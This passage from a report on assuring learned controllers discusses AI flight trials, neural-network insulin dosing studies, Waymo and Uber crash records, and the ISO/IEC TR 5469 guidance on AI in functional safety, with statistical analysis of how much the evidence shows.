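The best-known recent flights used learned controllers for dogfighting. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA flew learned agents on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. In September 2023 the agents flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, at distances down to 2,000 feet and speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. The agents had to follow training rules, such as keeping a minimum separation. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take control at any time, but according to DARPA they never had to during the dogfights.

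DARPA counted 21 flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software, or about 5,000 per flight. Because the software changed so much, the 21 flights cannot count as operating experience with one version. Such rapid changes are normal in research, and they suggest that the team learned a great deal.

Saab and the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Helsing's agent, Centaur, manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated long-range combat and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D.

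In both projects, the agent chose where the aircraft should go, and conventional flight control software moved the control surfaces and kept the aircraft stable. A bad choice could still have caused a collision or flown the aircraft into the ground, but a separate function can check altitude and distance whatever the agent's reason for turning, much as the airspace guard described earlier can check a boundary. No such simple check exists for the rapid small corrections that keep an unstable airframe under control. The flights therefore support using learned tactics on top of a conventional controller, but they do not show whether a network could also stabilise the aircraft.

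Learned control of stability has progressed furthest on small drones. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a race in Abu Dhabi, using a neural network that sent commands straight to the motors. A racing quadcopter is unstable without active control, so this is much closer to what the designers of the unstable aircraft intend. But a racing team loses only a race and a small drone in a crash, so it can accept a failure rate that no airline could.

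### Sensor, algorithm and pump

In an artificial pancreas, an algorithm reads the glucose sensor and sets the pump's dose every few minutes. The sensor and pump work under the skin, which delays both the measurement and the insulin's effect. According to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, researchers came to favour model-predictive control mainly because it is fairly easy to adjust to each patient and can allow for these delays, whereas simpler rules react only after glucose has changed. The algorithm predicts how glucose would change under different dosing plans, delivers the first part of the best one, and plans again at the next reading.

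Since the pump cannot take insulin back, its only way of correcting an overdose is to withhold the background insulin that the patient would otherwise receive. A simple model shows how limited this is. Suppose the patient normally receives 1 unit of background insulin an hour, each unit eventually lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the part of a dose that has yet to act shrinks with a time constant of two hours. The pump delivers E units too many, detects the mistake immediately, and withholds background insulin until it has made up the difference. The largest uncorrected effect is then that of

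E − 2 × ln(1 + E/2) units

| Extra insulin | Largest extra fall in glucose | Time after the dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 9 mg/dL | 49 minutes |
| 2 units | 31 mg/dL | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 4 units | 90 mg/dL | 2 hours 12 minutes |

Real insulin starts to act more slowly than in this model, and patients differ widely, but the pattern explains why a small error is harmless and a large one is not. If a patient's glucose started at a normal 120 mg/dL, four extra units would lower it to 30, which can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness, even though the pump detected the error at once. On the NF-15B, switching back to the standard law removed the network's influence almost immediately. After an insulin overdose, the patient has to eat sugar or get help, which requires being awake or having someone nearby.

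### The University of Virginia trial

Researchers at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to copy their own model-predictive algorithm and compared the two in people with type 1 diabetes. The training data came from about 4.5 million simulated days of the original algorithm. In the university's 2024 statement, *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*, project leader Boris Kovatchev called the study the first clinical trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas.

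Fifteen adults each spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one with the network and one with the original, in random order. Meals and activities were the same in both sessions. This is an efficient design because each person serves as their own comparison, so differences between patients largely cancel out. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, give the main results:

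| | Network | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Average glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Computing time per dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

After adjustment, the two controllers differed by only 0.63 percentage points in the share of time they kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the researchers recorded no adverse events. With either controller, glucose was below 70 mg/dL for about 20 minutes of an 18-hour experiment.

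The network's practical advantage was that it took less computation. It saved 7 milliseconds on the trial's hardware, which hardly matters for an algorithm that doses every few minutes, but the saving could matter on the small processor inside a pump. The network also does not need the original algorithm's iterative solver, which has to search for the best dose each time.

During the trial, both algorithms also ran in the background on identical inputs. Their recommendations differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour. This is very small, but a small average error does not rule out a large individual error, as the balancing robot showed. Fifteen people each spent 18 hours in experiments with the network, and over those 270 hours the average difference adds up to 8.4 units. Two mistaken doses of 4 units each, with near-perfect copying the rest of the time, would produce almost the same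 average. Nothing suggests that this happened, and such doses would probably have been visible in the glucose records.

A network that copied the original algorithm perfectly would also repeat its mistakes. The trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC) (2023)*, classes both the network and the original algorithm as investigational devices, although researchers had already tested the original in randomised trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved Control-IQ, a commercial system based on the university's earlier work, but that approval does not cover the network.

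### Protection outside the insulin network

The University of Virginia's registry entry for the trial, *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, describes a supervised hotel stay in which participants used a research pump and a commercial glucose sensor, connected through the university's experimental platform. The trial excluded people who had lost consciousness or had a seizure from low glucose in the previous year, and those with a recent episode of ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin. These precautions are sensible in a first trial, but they exclude some of the people most likely to have a severe event in ordinary use.

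The entry gives no dose limits outside the network. Kovatchev and others had proposed a layered design years earlier, in which a safety module at the bottom can reduce any dose the layers above request if it predicts low glucose. If a module like this was active in the trial, the glucose results would reflect both the network and the module. To separate their effects, researchers would have to publish the doses the network requested and the doses the pump delivered, and count how often they differed.

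Another trial in the review tested PEPPER, an adaptive dose calculator that learns from earlier cases and had safety limits around its recommendations. The limits restricted a median of 5% of each participant's meal doses, and participants accepted a median of 87% of the recommendations. Both the limits and the participants therefore changed the learned part's doses often enough to affect the results.

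Another trial compared two exercise-aware insulin systems that used the same neural network as the guard. The network predicted low glucose and suspended insulin delivery. Participants spent little time with low glucose on either system, but because both systems had the guard, the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the controllers.

According to Rodrigues and colleagues, the Virginia researchers themselves said that a network's decisions are hard to follow and stressed the need for external safety supervision. Kovatchev also hopes that a network will eventually learn from the data of the person wearing it. That would make supervision more important, because each patient would have a different controller that keeps changing, and results from fifteen other people would be weaker evidence of how it behaves.

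### AIDANET at home

A later pilot study tested the network outside the hotel with six adults. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems (2025)* compared seven days of each person's usual care, a commercial automated system that needed information about meals, with seven days on AIDANET, a system designed to work without it.

The network took up only 11 kilobytes, about a three-hundredth of the previous version. In a later analysis, 99% of its small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and the doses were identical when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. This is better evidence than an average because it covers most of the distribution and the situation in which extra insulin is most dangerous. It doesn't show how much the other 1% of doses differed, which is about three doses a day if the system decides on one every five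 minutes. A dose given at 120 mg/dL can also cause low glucose two hours later, so agreement below 70 mg/dL doesn't cover the earlier decisions that lead to low glucose.

Participants' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 66.4% of the time on AIDANET and 63.3% in usual care. It was below 70 mg/dL for 1.6% of the time on AIDANET (about 23 minutes a day) and 0.9% in usual care (about 13 minutes). With six people and large differences between them, neither comparison is firm. On two other single days, participants gave the system some information about meals. Time in range was 70.5% with a simplified method called "Easy Bolus" and 57.1% with carbohydrate counting. More exact information is unlikely to have made control worse, and the researchers suspected cautious insulin settings and differences in what people ate. The one-day figures from such a small study are too noisy to show the best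 way to handle meals.

The study had no serious adverse events. The participants lived at home, but the researchers monitored them remotely, so this was not ordinary use.

Rodrigues and colleagues searched three medical databases up to 24 July 2026 and found seven randomised trials of insulin systems with some form of AI, all published between 2020 and 2025. Only the Virginia trial and AIDANET replaced the dosing algorithm itself with a neural network, and together they tested such controllers on 21 participants.

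### Counting interventions as well as harm

A supervised trial can go well because the controller performs well or because supervisors correct its mistakes. The table lists who or what could have intervened in each trial and how much of that protection a user would still have after the trial.

| Trial | Job of the network | Protection during the trial | Protection left in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
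| NF-15B | corrections to a conventional law | floating limiter, standard law, pilots, control room, load limits | limiter and standard law if designers keep them, and a pilot with less training in the system |
| X-62A and Gripen E | choice of manoeuvre | conventional flight control, pilot on board, training rules | conventional flight control, but no pilot in an uncrewed aircraft |
| Virginia trial | insulin dose | staff in a hotel, selected patients, possibly a safety module | alarms, the patient and perhaps a safety module |
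| AIDANET | insulin dose | remote monitoring, patients at home | alarms and the patient |

The difference matters most for the two insulin systems. A patient asleep at home with a pump has much less protection than one in a hotel with staff watching, and sleep is when an automatic pump is most useful.

Trials can still provide evidence about the controller if researchers count interventions. The absence of crashes is weak evidence about the X-62A's agents, because the safety pilots would have tried to prevent one. It is more informative that no safety pilot took over during the dogfights, since an agent that often put the aircraft in danger would have caused some takeovers. When takeovers do occur, each is worth analysing as a possible accident. Researchers can replay it in simulation to estimate what would have happened without help, though the estimate depends on the simulator's accuracy.

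The count of interventions has to include those by every safeguard. If the safety pilot never intervened but the limiter did so twenty times, the network's output was wrong, or at least unusual, twenty times. The count also depends on the threshold for intervening. A nervous supervisor takes over when nothing is wrong, and a confident one lets the controller recover from situations that might have gone badly, so two trials with the same controller could report very different numbers of interventions.

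Researchers can also test the supervision itself. The developers of the bionic pancreas, another automated insulin system, planned a trial to measure how removing remote glucose monitoring by staff affected low glucose. *The Monitoring Study* explains that ordinary users would not have this monitoring, and that providing it on a commercial scale would not be feasible. This is a good model for trials of learned controllers, which could begin with full supervision and withdraw one layer at a time, as long as the evidence from each stage justified the next.

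Removing the layers of protection is harder on an unstable aircraft, because once the last conventional controller is gone, the first serious error may destroy the aircraft. The designers could instead keep that controller on board, inactive unless the network fails. This is safer, but the network would never fly without protection, so they would have to estimate its unprotected failure rate from how often the conventional controller took over.

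### Why 15 people cannot reveal a rare severe event

The absence of severe events in the Virginia trial is reassuring only about very common dangers. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a six-month trial of commercial systems, reports 1.82 episodes of severe low glucose per 100 patient-years on automated delivery. This rate is very uncertain because it probably reflects a single episode among the 129 people in that group, but it gives a rough idea of how often such episodes occur.

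The 270 hours on the Virginia network amount to 0.031 patient-years. At the rate from the commercial systems, the chance of seeing even one severe episode was

0.0182 × 0.031 ≈ 0.0006

or about one in 1,800. If the network had been 100 times as dangerous, the trial would still have had a 95% chance of finishing without a severe episode.

By the rule of three, which divides three by the exposure, the trial rules out only rates above 97 severe episodes per patient-year, or almost two a week. AIDANET's 42 patient-days rule out only rates above 26 per patient-year, or about one every two weeks. Both rates are high enough that any doctor would notice the problem within a month.

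Supervision weakens even these limits. If only a share m of the controller's dangerous errors get past the supervisors and cause harm, then after t years without a severe episode the limit on the rate of dangerous errors is

3 / (m × t)

If the hotel staff would have prevented 99 out of 100 severe episodes, m is 0.01 and the limit for the Virginia trial rises to 9,700 dangerous errors a year, more than one an hour. An assessor who observes no harm therefore learns almost nothing about how the network would perform without the staff.

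The continuous glucose record is much more informative. It contains hundreds of readings per session, and a controller that frequently gave too much insulin would have kept participants below 70 mg/dL for more than 20 minutes of each session. The trial could therefore show that the two algorithms performed similarly in ordinary conditions. But severe episodes often come from unusual combinations of events, such as a false sensor reading during the night after heavy exercise. A hotel stay with the same meals and activities in both sessions produces few such combinations, and the glucose record cannot show how the network would respond to situations it never encountered.

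Researchers would need roughly 1,250 people on each controller for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that a network doubles the rate of severe episodes from 1.82 to 3.64 per 100 patient-years. That is feasible for a manufacturer with an established product, but the result would apply only to the version of the network tested and to patients who had the same alarms, dose limits and help from other people.

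## Operating records of automated cars

Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, while only 21 people took part in the trials of neural networks that dose insulin. A record of that many miles can reveal injury rates that no trial could. Other companies release few or no mileage figures, so most of what outsiders know about driverless crash rates comes from Waymo's fleet.

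### Stopping the car and guarding the driving

A driverless car can stop, which an unstable aircraft cannot, but a stopped car is not always safe. It may be in a fast lane or on a railway crossing. Pulling over can also do harm. In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her, which probably added to her injuries. Pulling over is a sensible response to many other collisions.

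Whether a car should stop, steer or drive on depends on what is around it. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a typical design. A learned perception system turns data from cameras and lidars (laser range sensors) into a model of the road, with the lanes and the positions of other road users and obstructions. A separate action system uses the model to plan the car's path. A conventional guard can check the planned path against the same model, but if a cyclist is missing from the model, the guard will approve a path that hits the cyclist.

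Developers can add other kinds of protection, each with its own gap:

| Protection | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Guard that checks plans against the car's own model of the road | bad plans | anything missing from the model |
| Second learned perception system with its own guard | some errors in the first model | scenes that both systems misread |
| Radar with automatic emergency braking | large objects straight ahead | most crossing traffic, and dangers that braking cannot avoid |
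| Fallback computer that stops the car | a dead or frozen main computer | plausible but wrong commands |

Emergency braking is the easiest of these to assure. Bloomfield and Rushby think strong assurance is feasible for a narrow task such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But the emergency system may brake when the main system was about to steer round the obstacle, and hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. In one of their examples, the main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. A second learned system could prevent this by changing lanes earlier as a precaution. It would only have to make emergency braking less frequent, not guarantee safety.

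Some developers instead train a network end to end to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Such a network may not produce a model of the road that a conventional guard could check. In that case, the guard needs its own perception system, which costs more but does not necessarily repeat the network's mistakes. Without a guard, the safety argument depends almost entirely on tests and the driving record.

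Crash records cannot show which design is safer. Waymo's downloadable data files cover miles, crashes and human benchmarks, but not how often a guard or fallback computer overrode the main system. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the fleet's safety comes from the learned driving system and how much from the guards and fallback computers.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car under automated control hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the car's sensors had detected her, but that the software kept changing its classification of her and the bicycle during the last five seconds before the crash. Cars, cyclists and pedestrians move differently, so a system that keeps changing the label has little basis for predicting the object's path.

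Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it in favour of its own system, which did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision. Volvo's system might not have prevented the crash, but it did not depend on Uber's classification. With it switched off, the test driver was the only remaining protection, and the US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone.

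A test driver can be a weak safeguard because supervision is monotonous. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns of attention fatigue in drivers who supervise partly automated cars. According to Ladkin, the Board found that Uber's 40 or so test cars had been involved in 37 incidents, many of them collisions, in the previous year and a half.

### What the crash comparisons show

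The newest independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

Their main difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash. Until 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, required companies to report even trivial contacts, whereas human drivers don't report about half of their crashes. The researchers reduced 1,692 company reports to 977 separate incidents and removed those that happened off public roads or under manual driving, and those that weren't real crashes. They then judged from the written descriptions of the remaining 736 whether a reasonable person would have called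 the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, and 64 of those crashes involved driverless Waymo cars.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
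| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall reduction of 68% is far too large to be due to chance. The cyclist figure is compatible with anything from 62% fewer crashes to almost four times as many. The method relies on judgement, but its results agree with other evidence, since police involvement appears in 68% of the reports that the researchers rated as clearly reportable and in 16% of those they rated as not reportable.

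Waymo's own figures cover more than five times as many miles. They show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. The additional miles make the result for cyclists much clearer. There were nine injury crashes involving cyclists, where the benchmark predicts 65, and seven involving pedestrians, where it predicts 93. The methods behind these figures are peer-reviewed, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles.

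The smallest reduction is in front-to-rear crashes. Waymo counts 88 with injuries, compared with a predicted 169, and these 88 are about half of all its injury crashes. In the IIHS data, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars much more often than the reverse. A car that brakes sooner or harder than the driver behind expects can contribute to such a crash even if it is not legally at fault. Waymo rightly includes these crashes in its safety record regardless of fault.

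Comparing types of crashes by their share of all crashes can mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a type's share falls only if its rate falls by more than the overall crash rate does. In the IIHS data, side-on and angled crashes make up 36% of Waymo's crashes and 29% of human drivers', although Waymo has 61% fewer of them per mile than they do.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than its human benchmark predicts. The published figures imply about three such crashes, against a predicted 58. If the benchmark is exact, the true rate lies between 1% and 15% of the human rate with 95% confidence. Waymo marks a crash's severity "unknown" until it has a police report. With so few confirmed cases, the percentage could change noticeably if a few of the unknown ones turn out to belong in this category.

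### How many miles without a death

NHTSA (2026) estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2025. By the rule of three, the claim that a fleet's death rate is no higher needs

3 / (1.10 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 273 million miles without a death

for 95% confidence. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, which would raise the figure to 294 million. The full-year rate is the better guide, because Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, gives 1.05 for the first half of 2025, also below that year's average.

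Waymo's 271.3 million miles nearly reach 273 million, but the national rate is a poor benchmark for them. It includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts deaths rather than vehicles. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure rises by one, although both drivers were in a fatal crash. A fleet counts every fatal crash that involves one of its cars, so the human figure should count each vehicle too. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes on comparable roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That is twice the national death rate, so it halves the miles needed:

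| Fatal crashes during the record | Miles needed, national death rate | Miles needed, local rate per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 273 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 286 million |

Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles up to 2024. At the local human rate, the expected number over that distance is 1.1 and the chance of having none is one in three, so the record is weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

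The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of covering the required distance without a death, and a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate has only a 55% chance. A single death would therefore not show that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers, though investigators might still find that a serious fault caused it.

The large fall in injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but to estimate its size, an assessor would have to assume that the car's crashes have the same mix of severities as human drivers' crashes. That assumption may not hold, because a learned controller could avoid thousands of minor collisions and still fail at full speed in a rare situation that an attentive person would find easy, as the Uber car did.

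This standard is much less strict than the one for the unstable aircraft. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 55 times the aircraft's target of 10⁻⁸. Waymo's whole record is about 11 million hours, less than 4% of the 3 × 10⁸ hours the aircraft's designers would need.

### Roads, weather and the human benchmark

Critics can object that Waymo drives on easier roads in better weather. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS data happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. None of its cities gets much snow. Waymo replies that the human benchmark comes from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and is weighted toward the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. The company concedes that it cannot adjust for time of day, because the public data on human mileage are annual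 averages.

The comparison supports a claim about those cities and roads, but not about other conditions, such as a blizzard in Minneapolis. Even within one city, the size of the benefit depends on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of the injury crashes that people do not report, which multiplies the rate by about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other nearby places, whereas Waymo concentrates on the streets its cars use. The two methods also count Waymo's crashes differently and cover different years. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark under both methods, by 90% under its own and 76% under the other.

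The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues stress that beating this average does not make a car "safe", and that comparing the car with how well people could drive is just as legitimate. Waymo answers that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change safety on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive. About 30% of US road deaths involve a driver over the alcohol limit. As a rough adjustment, leaving those deaths out and assuming that such drivers cover few miles would raise the requirement from 273 million to about 390 million miles.

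*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the average driver and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance, a stricter benchmark. The age of the average driver's car therefore explains little of the difference.

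### Empty cars and remote staff

A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, so fewer people can be hurt. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved an empty Waymo car. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the car was occupied. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy even in an empty car. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle fell by 82%, as did injury crashes. This reply is good because the airbag result shows that the cars have fewer severe collisions, not just fewer occupants.

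Remote help is harder to account for, because Waymo's crash rate describes the cars together with the human agents they can ask for information in unusual situations. The company says that an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice, and that the cars count as autonomous. But to separate the cars' performance from the agents', outsiders would need to know how often the cars ask for help, how often an agent's answer prevents a dangerous mistake, and what happens when the connection fails. None of the files Waymo lists for download covers this. Requests for help are comparable to interventions in a supervised trial, except that a commercial service keeps its agents after the trial ends. If each agent later looks after many more cars, the old crash rate may no longer apply.

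### A record spread over many software versions

Waymo's record also combines many versions of the software, although a count of failure-free operation strictly applies to one version. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions, and that researchers have long grouped different versions, and even different manufacturers, when studying technologies such as automatic emergency braking. It also says that it assesses every new version against acceptance criteria before release.

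The first reply is reasonable for a question about the past, such as how many injuries the fleet has avoided, but it does not show that a version released last week is as good as earlier versions were on average. How much the record helps in judging the new version depends on how common the harm is.

Waymo drives about four million miles a week. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes, the company could expect about 21 of them in four weeks instead of 11, and would probably notice. If the new version doubled the rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the company could expect about five in a year instead of two, a difference that chance alone often produces. A fleet record can therefore show a change in common harms within weeks, but a change in the rarest and worst harms may stay hidden until long after the next update.

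Fast growth makes more of the record recent. Waymo's total rose from 170.7 million miles in December 2025 to 271.3 million in June 2026, so more than a third of the miles were driven in those six months. If the software had not changed during that time, those roughly 100 million miles would have been ample for comparing Waymo's injury rate with human drivers'. But a fleet that had fatal crashes at the local human rate would still have had an 11% chance of driving that far without one.

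### Evidence before deployment

Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. But a developer that acts on this result has to know before release that its car is at least slightly safer, and it has no driverless record to show this until it takes the human out of the car.

Some of the missing evidence can come from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes of human-driven cars in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided all the collisions when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the reconstructions include only situations that people got into, so they leave out dangers that a learned controller might create itself, such as the flickering classification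 in Tempe.

Outside testers can also reject a poor system quickly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had six of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once in 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average person. A few thousand test miles are enough to reject a system that crashes this often. Showing that a good system crashes no more often than people do would take about a million crash-free miles, if dangerous situations came up as often as they do on real roads.

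The contrast with Waymo also shows that a good record for one company's cars does not apply to driverless cars in general. Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation in the IIHS data, but without mileage figures nobody outside the company can tell whether that number is high for the distance driven.

Even Waymo's record provides little evidence of how safe its cars are in their first months in a new city. In Austin, its cars had two police-reportable crashes in their first 555,000 driverless miles, a slightly higher rate than that of human drivers. With so few crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. By June 2026, after 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark there.

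## What standards and regulators ask for

A manufacturer with good test results, a proof or a long driving record still has to persuade a regulator or an independent assessor that the evidence is enough. Standards and regulations set out what they accept. Most assume that engineers write software from a specification, and the newer ones on machine learning are easiest to satisfy when a conventional system can take over if the network fails.

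### Usage levels and technology classes

The most general text is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements, although Ladkin points out that courts also treat such documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it word for word as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

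TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by two criteria. The usage level describes the job that the AI does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of a safety-related system, able to make automated decisions | network that stabilises the aircraft or sets insulin doses |
| A2 | part of a safety-related system, but makes no automated decisions | network that looks for signs of wear in the actuators |
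| B1 | development tool for a function that can make automated decisions | program that learns good settings for a conventional controller |
| B2 | development tool for a function that makes no automated decisions | program that suggests tests for a warning display |
| C | outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | network that controls the steam vessel, because its failures place demands on the trip |
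| D | outside the safety function and unable to affect it | network on a separate computer that predicts the vessel's energy use |

The technology class describes how well engineers can assure the AI. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are sufficient. In Class II, they are insufficient, but engineers can fill the gap with other methods. In Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. Parts of the same system can belong to different classes. For example, the software libraries that run a network may be in Class I while the network itself is in Class II or III.

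An insulin controller like AIDANET's, with an 11-kilobyte network, would probably be A1 and Class II, because engineers can analyse a small network and compare its doses with the original algorithm's. The unstable aircraft's network is also A1. It might be Class II if it is small and reads only measured angles and speeds, but a large network that flies by camera would be hard to justify as anything other than Class III.

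For A1 and Class II, TR 5469 calls for an "appropriate set of requirements", which engineers have to work out for each application. For A1 and Class III, it offers no route to approval. It also restricts levels A1 to C to networks that have finished learning before they enter service. The NF-15B's networks, which learned in flight, would not qualify, and nor would an insulin controller that kept adapting to its wearer. (Elsewhere the text is less strict, and calls only for very careful consideration before adaptive systems are used at levels A to C.)

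KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, criticised the scheme in 2022, before publication. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* objects that the usage levels ignore the actual risk of the whole system. A network that could crash an airliner and one that could at worst bruise a finger may both be classed as A1. This is a weakness if designers use the table alone. It matters less if they first do an ordinary risk assessment and set a target failure rate, since the table then only shows how difficult the assurance will be.

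### Evidence under TR 5469

IEC 61508 reduces risk in three steps: a safe basic design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. TR 5469 covers AI only in the second step. The steam vessel's trip fits that step because it is a protective device. The unstable aircraft's controller does not, because the aircraft cannot fly without it. Its designers can still use much of TR 5469's advice, but they have to apply it to a system with a different purpose.

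Much of the advice on testing concerns data. Engineers start from the list of hazards and check four things. For an insulin controller and the hazard of low glucose on the night after exercise, they would ask:

1. Does the data include such nights?
2. Does it cover the reasonable variations, such as different kinds of exercise and a drifting sensor?
3. Is there enough of it, and is it diverse enough?
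4. Do the doses stay stable when the inputs vary in ways that an expert would consider the same situation?

This is better than reporting a single accuracy figure, but it works only for hazards on the list. The designers of the Qantas A330 had not fully considered frequent spikes from one sensor unit, so a data set based on their hazard list would probably have omitted them.

TR 5469 states that testing gives no hard upper limit on a network's error rate, only a confidence interval that depends on realistic test data. Engineers may add extra examples of rare but serious events to the test data, which helps to find faults. To calculate a failure rate from such a test, they would have to weight the results by how often each event really occurs, which is unknown for the rarest events.

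Reinforcement learning raises another difficulty because engineers often cannot reliably determine what the right output would have been. One remedy in TR 5469 is to redesign the system so that the network no longer affects the risk directly, which moves it to level C. The vessel's network is already at level C, but this remedy would work for the unstable aircraft only if it carried another system that could fly it.

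According to the architecture section of the Bureau of Indian Standards text, any one of three options can be sufficient: a conventional backup, a supervisor that keeps the network within limits, or several networks with a vote between them. For systems with dynamics, a monitor must also switch while a safe state is still reachable, which is equivalent to staying in the recoverable set.

Voting is the least convincing option for a system with no conventional backup. TR 5469 suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Demonstrating a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would again take about 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours in a simulator that reproduces the situations both networks might misread.

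### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin doubts that TR 5469 fits control systems at all. He quotes a passage that describes AI as an algorithm combined with a model. The model holds knowledge about a subject, and the algorithm queries it to produce, for example, a prediction. Ladkin compares such a model to an oracle. A program that uses a network to check whether a medical scan looks abnormal fits this description well.

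In the passage Ladkin quotes, an algorithm queries a model whenever it needs information. The algorithm encodes little knowledge of the application's goals and has no safety role of its own, so the methods of IEC 61508 can often deal with it. The NF-15B does not fit this description. The designers of a feedback controller decide in advance what information it receives, and its commands to actuators change what the sensors measure next. An adaptive controller encodes all the knowledge of the application's goals and contains the learned part itself, and a wrong command from it can cause harm. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately cover the safety of such controllers.

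The 2024 edition differs from the passage he quotes. It describes AI as a model combined with parameters that hold the learned knowledge, with safety depending on both. This answers part of the objection, because engineers clearly have to assure a flight network's weights.

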